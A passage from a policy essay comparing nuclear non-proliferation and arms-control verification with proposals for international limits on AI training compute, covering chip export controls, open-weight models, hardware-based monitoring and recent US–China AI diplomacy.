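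Later proposals fill in the details and give the agency different jobs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system to block training runs above a set size, and cites the NPT as one of its models. The thresholds it mentions include 10^25 calculations for a single run and 10^20 calculations per second for a cluster of chips. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the limit for a run in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. Monthly inspections, like those for highly enriched uranium, would come far too late, which helps explain why the paper calls for limits built into the chips themselves.

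In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes giving an IAEA-like body almost the opposite task. He wants models to stay widely available, because most countries cannot train their own, and wants safeguards built into the hardware that runs them.

Two other proposals borrow more from the treaty than from the agency. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), as Hatz summarizes it, has three commitments: members regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and deny essential inputs to countries that stay out. The first commitment improves on the NPT by binding the leading countries from the start, whereas under the NPT the nuclear powers agreed only to negotiate. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) propose an "NPT+", which combines rules against the technology's spread with rules on how states may use it.

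### Would the bargain work for AI?

The main difficulty is who would be inspected. The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, and the same five have vetoes in the Security Council. The two countries that matter most for AI, the United States and China, are among them. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, measured by the performance of its chip clusters, and China about 15%. A treaty that copied the NPT's exemption would therefore leave out about 90% of the capacity it was meant to control. If the treaty did cover those two countries, either could veto its own punishment. Proposals for an IAEA for AI need a means of enforcement other than referral to the Security Council.

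Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) doubt that the United States and China would agree to anything yet. They argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no such shared understanding about AI, and a plan that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to the other.

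The timing fits, but 1968 is a single case, and the treaty required the superpowers to give up very little. Both wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany and others, and they could have wanted that even if they had not been equally vulnerable. Defenders of an AI treaty can also reply that the vulnerability already exists, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that each power could sabotage the other's AI projects. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the political will is missing, but say they aim to have a workable design ready. That is reasonable, given how much time the Americans lost in 1945 working out what to propose, but it does not show that the will is going to emerge.

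Resentment would build more slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that a club of advanced countries could deepen global inequality. Sharing the benefits, as O'Keefe suggests, would help, but the NPT also promised to share benefits. After half a century, many of its members are still angry that the powerful states exempted themselves from its ban on nuclear weapons.

The objection that private companies build AI seems weaker. Private companies also own many nuclear power stations, and the IAEA inspects them because their governments have signed agreements that require access for inspectors. Governments could sign similar agreements covering AI companies. The companies would resist, and they have more money and influence than most electricity suppliers, but that is a political obstacle rather than a flaw in the model.

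### Export controls and open weights

Export controls affect whether a country gets the nuclear technology that inspectors would monitor under safeguards. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group added equipment with both civil and nuclear uses to its lists, and began requiring IAEA safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material for major sales. The rules are not legally binding, and the group made an exception for India in 2008.

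American controls on advanced chips, which began in earnest in October 2022, have a similar purpose, but they are written by one government and aimed mainly at China. The United States has also persuaded some allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. A country that wants a reactor can usually qualify by letting inspectors in, but China has no such incentive to open its data centres, because doing so would not get it the best chips. Chips for Peace would offer that sort of exchange.

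People have evaded controls on both nuclear technology and AI chips. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2025 American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, as Gomes recounts. Chips are also harder to control than centrifuges because customers can use them over the internet from another country. Chinese companies could rent time on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. To enforce it, officials will need to know who is using a chip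 as well as where it is.

Open weights are harder still to control. Khan's customers bought designs and parts but still needed years to produce enriched uranium, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product. The accounting behind safeguards doesn't help either, because it looks for missing material, and copying a file leaves the original in place. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and many smaller models run on ordinary computers.

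Gomes argues that restricting open models would not solve the problem, because safety training is not secure in closed models either. He cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. But a company that runs a closed model can notice the abuse and cut off the customer, which is impossible once the model's weights are on someone else's machine. Gomes proposes building safeguards into chips, but acknowledges that this would not cover older hardware already in use. A treaty could still restrict the training of a dangerous model or require tests before anyone released its weights. After the release, inspectors could check only the computers large enough to run it.

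## From SALT to New START, and how limits on AI could be checked

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their nuclear arsenals separately from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which set no ceiling on them. Each government checked the other's compliance itself instead of relying on an agency like the IAEA, so the limits they could set depended heavily on what each would let the other see.

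They ran into this problem first over nuclear tests. Early in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, and, as Daley points out, neither came from a seismologist. The two sides disagreed about other things too, and that August they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, and states later carried out well over a thousand of them.

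Technical doubts about detecting nuclear tests later shrank. A network of about 300 sensors, designed for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, detected all six of North Korea's known tests, according to Baker. But the treaty has never entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

### From launchers to warheads

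The first SALT agreements, signed in 1972, were the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Interim Agreement. The ABM Treaty limited each side to two missile defence sites, later cut to one, with 100 interceptors per site. It limited defences because a country facing a strong missile defence would want more missiles to get through it. The Interim Agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers and capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

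The Soviets refused inspections for fear of espionage, so each side relied on "national technical means", chiefly its own satellites. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide weapons from them. This worked fairly well for large, immobile objects such as missile silos. In 1983 American satellites also detected a radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty, and the Soviets admitted the breach in 1989.

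Satellite images show how many silos a country has but not how many warheads each missile carries. The United States had already begun to fit its missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Its 550 Minuteman III missiles carried three each, for a total of 1,650 in silos that had once held 550. Thirty-one submarines with 16 tubes each received Poseidon missiles with about ten warheads apiece, or nearly 5,000 in all. The Soviet Union followed, and over the 1970s both countries more than doubled their number of long-range warheads. The 1979 SALT II treaty would have capped the number of missiles with multiple warheads, but the US Senate never approved it.

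The INF Treaty of 1987 avoided the counting problem by banning a whole class of weapon, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 of them and let inspectors in to check. But the banned Soviet SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. American inspectors therefore kept a permanent post at the gate of the factory in Votkinsk, where they could examine anything large enough to be an SS-20.

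START I, in 1991, finally limited warheads, allowing each side 6,000 on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each side told the other where all its missiles and bombers were, and shared the data that missiles transmit during test flights. The treaty counted warheads by assigning a set number to each type of missile. New START, in 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed 18 inspections a year and let inspectors count the warheads on a particular missile. It still counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more.

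Moving from counting silos to counting warheads took 38 years, and each step required closer access. Inspectors visited only declared sites, so states relied on satellites and spies to find secret ones. The states also kept some ways to hide their forces. For example, START I let either side suspend almost the entire inspection system in a crisis so that it could disperse its forces.

### What the ceilings achieved

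Baker finds no known major failure of detection under the INF Treaty, START I or New START. But neither side seems to have tried to keep a force far above the ceilings, so the verification systems were never tested against cheating on that scale. The one serious accusation of secret cheating came in 2014, when the United States said that Russia had tested a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia had begun developing the missile about five years earlier, though it may not have been recognizable as a violation until late in its testing. By 2019, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of them.

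Violations were detected reasonably well but enforcement was poor. The United States knew for years that Russia was violating the treaty and could not get it to stop. The United States withdrew in 2019, partly because China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, the peak, and has about 12,000 now. Treaties account for only part of this decline, because they covered long-range weapons ready for use and the missiles banned in 1987, not total stockpiles. Many of the warheads that disappeared were short-range ones, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev began to withdraw in 1991 through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspectors. A 2002 agreement, SORT, had no verification of its own, but American intelligence expected Russia to comply because a large arsenal is expensive. Baker quotes the arms control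 expert Jeffrey Lewis, who called SORT "domestic political theater".

The end of the Cold War probably explains most of the reduction in nuclear arsenals. The INF Treaty is the best evidence that agreements also contributed, since both sides had recently deployed the missiles they gave up, and it is hard to imagine either destroying all of them unless the other did the same. Inspections also gave each side's planners a reason not to assume the worst about the other.

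New START inspections stopped with the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues note that both Russia and the United States still said they would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the failure to extend it on the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal.

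The centre doubts that the Cold War model can be adapted to three nuclear peers, and arithmetic supports that doubt. Two rivals can accept equal ceilings, but if each of three countries wants at least as many warheads as the other two combined, no ceilings above zero will satisfy them all.

### Checking a limit on AI training

Baker, who did his 2023 study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, considers one narrow kind of AI rule, a limit on training runs that need thousands of specialized chips. Each chip would carry a built-in mechanism, such as a log of its activity that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. Inspectors would confirm that the chips were where their owners said and that the mechanisms were intact. He foresees three obstacles, and argues that with enough preparation each would be no worse than something states accepted in nuclear arms control.

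Secrecy is the most serious problem. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Companies will worry that inspectors might steal models or data. Under New START, inspectors stood next to open missiles and counted the warheads, which had soft covers to hide their design. Nobody yet has an equally trusted way to inspect chips without revealing the models or data on them, and Baker's conclusion depends on someone developing one.

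The cost of verification looks manageable. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year and had a verification budget of about $150 million in 2022. Baker estimates that stopping nuclear plants for inspections costs about 0.002% of world output. His estimate for AI is 0.006%, even on the extreme assumptions that AI chips produce all world output and that checking one chip idles a hundred chips for a day. He leaves out the cost of designing and making the new chips, which could be much larger.

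The last obstacle is the lack of precedents. Baker suggests starting with a weak verification system and leaving room to strengthen it, as the superpowers did when they allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. This is sensible, but the superpowers took decades to strengthen their system, and one for AI would have to mature much faster.

Because the plan treats chips rather as the IAEA treats nuclear material, it matters how alike the two are.

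| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Mines and plants in many countries | A few companies make the most advanced |
| Form | Often bulk material, which a state can skim | Separate items, which can carry unique identifiers |
| Traces | Enrichment scatters particles that swabs pick up | No obvious equivalent |
| Signs of misuse | Highly enriched uranium is itself evidence | A chip may look the same after a forbidden run |
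| Lifetime | Plutonium lasts for thousands of years | Chips fall behind within years |
| Amount needed | Physics sets a minimum of a few kilograms | Falls as algorithms improve |

Chips are easier to count than uranium, but an inspector learns less from the count. An inspector who finds all the declared plutonium knows that nobody has put it in a bomb, but one who finds all the declared chips still doesn't know what they computed. Inspectors therefore depend heavily on the logs to find out.

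Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and has tampered with 1,000 of them. Checking about 230 chips at random would give inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one altered chip, by the same formula they can use for plutonium containers. If the country altered only 100, inspectors would have to check about 2,280 for the same chance. Both figures assume that the test always detects an altered chip. If it detects one only half the time, inspectors need roughly twice as many checks.

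Sampling at declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones. To find those, Baker would track chips from the factory onwards, monitor purchases of data-centre equipment, and use satellites and short-notice inspections. The concentration of chipmaking helps a great deal with this, though it would not help find chips smuggled before the agreement began.

Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) set out six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation without the others. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices: taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Inspectors could compare the sensor measurements with the work a data centre's operator claims it has done. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and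 national intelligence.

The layers that rely on technology are not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowing and interviews could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff. So the preparations that the 2023 argument depended on were still largely undone in 2025.

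### Would a compute limit fail as launcher limits did?

The SALT negotiators chose to limit launchers partly because satellites could count them. Compute appeals to people who design AI treaties for much the same reason, since a large training run needs thousands of chips, a building and a lot of electricity. But AI capability could grow under a compute ceiling, as the number of warheads grew under the launcher ceiling.

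The clearest example so far concerns two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Developers first train a model to predict text, which they call pretraining, and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The usual measure of pretraining is loss, meaning how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In SALT terms, OpenAI had put more warheads on the same missile. (That comparison is an inference, and Lorica does not make it.)

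This example counts most heavily against a limit on pretraining. A limit on all training compute would cover reinforcement learning, but it would still miss better algorithms and, as Daley observes, the gains from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

Progress in pretraining appears to have sped up recently. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) used OpenAI's loss figures for 13 of its models, measured on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If better algorithms caused most of this speedup, a fixed limit on compute would not have prevented most of it.

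But the cause is disputed. A forum commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI struggled with pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, applied the research it had accumulated all at once and then ran larger training runs. If so, a compute limit would have prevented part of the gain. The loss figures alone cannot show how large a part, so they are weaker evidence for the launcher comparison than GPT-4o and o3.

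Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different unit for limits. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss does reflect improvements in algorithms. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. According to Lorica's summary, these include that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

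Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that different companies' scores are hard to compare because they depend on the data and on how each model splits up text. He also points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit set just below GPT-4's level would have permitted nearly all of the company's progress in that time.

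No single unit of measurement seems safe to rely on, so a treaty would need a way to change its limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. The nuclear record supports giving a panel that power in advance. Baker found that IAEA reforms needing only a majority vote spread much faster than those each country had to ratify.

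The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, goes further in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, only about three times what GPT-3 took in 2020, and monitor those above 10^22. It would also restrict research on better algorithms, which closes the gap in theory. But algorithm research needs far less equipment than a large training run, and inspectors would find it much harder to detect.

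NIPP, an American defence policy institute, calls it a "category error" to apply arms control's "count-and-cap" logic to AI, a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over compute, factories, talent and energy. This overstates the problem of verification, since chips can be counted. The objection is stronger when applied to countries' motives, because a cap on missiles had little effect on the superpowers outside their armed forces, whereas a cap on compute could hold back much of an economy.

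### Access that reassures and access that exposes

Daley takes the first of his three warnings from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who set out to explain why arms control is so rare. A state will accept a limit only if it can see enough to catch its rival cheating. But the access that reveals cheating can also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they cannot make a deal, even if both want the limit.

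Missile silos are easy to check because they are visible by satellite. Biological weapons are hard to check because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and inspecting the building around it could expose trade secrets. Daley puts AI between the two. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector who checked a training run might also learn how quickly a country could gather compute in an emergency and where its bottlenecks are.

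Daley's central claim is that with AI the familiar problems of verification affect one another, so that easing one can worsen another. A rival with better analysis could work out a laboratory's schedule by combining even a narrow compliance report with power use, satellite images and hiring records. The laboratory would then want to disclose less, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty could use that doubt to demand more inspections. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban used doubts about verification in a similar way. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity weakens its seismic signal, and they stressed the assumptions under which this would work best.

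Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should let the inspected country confirm that it revealed its compliance and as little else as possible. The soft covers on New START warheads were a simple filter, and they worked because inspectors only needed to count the warheads. Inspectors checking a training run need to know something about the computation itself, which is much closer to what the country wants to keep secret. Daley admits that nobody has shown that a filter for AI would work against a hostile state.

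His claim that better monitoring can make agreement harder is plausible but unproven. He gives no case in which it caused a treaty to fail, and political change has sometimes mattered more than technology. The Soviet Union refused inspectors in 1972 and accepted them in 1987, after Gorbachev had come to power. Disclosure can also be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures even though he acknowledged that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

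Daley's point about timing is harder to answer. The United States could safely take five years to accuse Russia of violating the INF Treaty, because a few dozen missiles did not change the balance of power. The largest AI training runs last about three or four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. If inspectors discovered a forbidden run after its developer had copied the model, they would be too late to stop it from spreading.

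Partly for this reason, Daley considers a more modest agreement than a cap. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but both could keep building. Each would gain some protection against surprise. Even this agreement would work only if neither country expected a short lead to become permanent. A government that expects lasting dominance has no reason to warn its rival, even if verification improves.

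So far, the United States and China have announced much less. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. None of these announcements limits training runs or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. The incident channel is the closest to the warning system Daley describes, but he wants notice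 before a training run starts, and the channel would presumably be used only after something had gone wrong.
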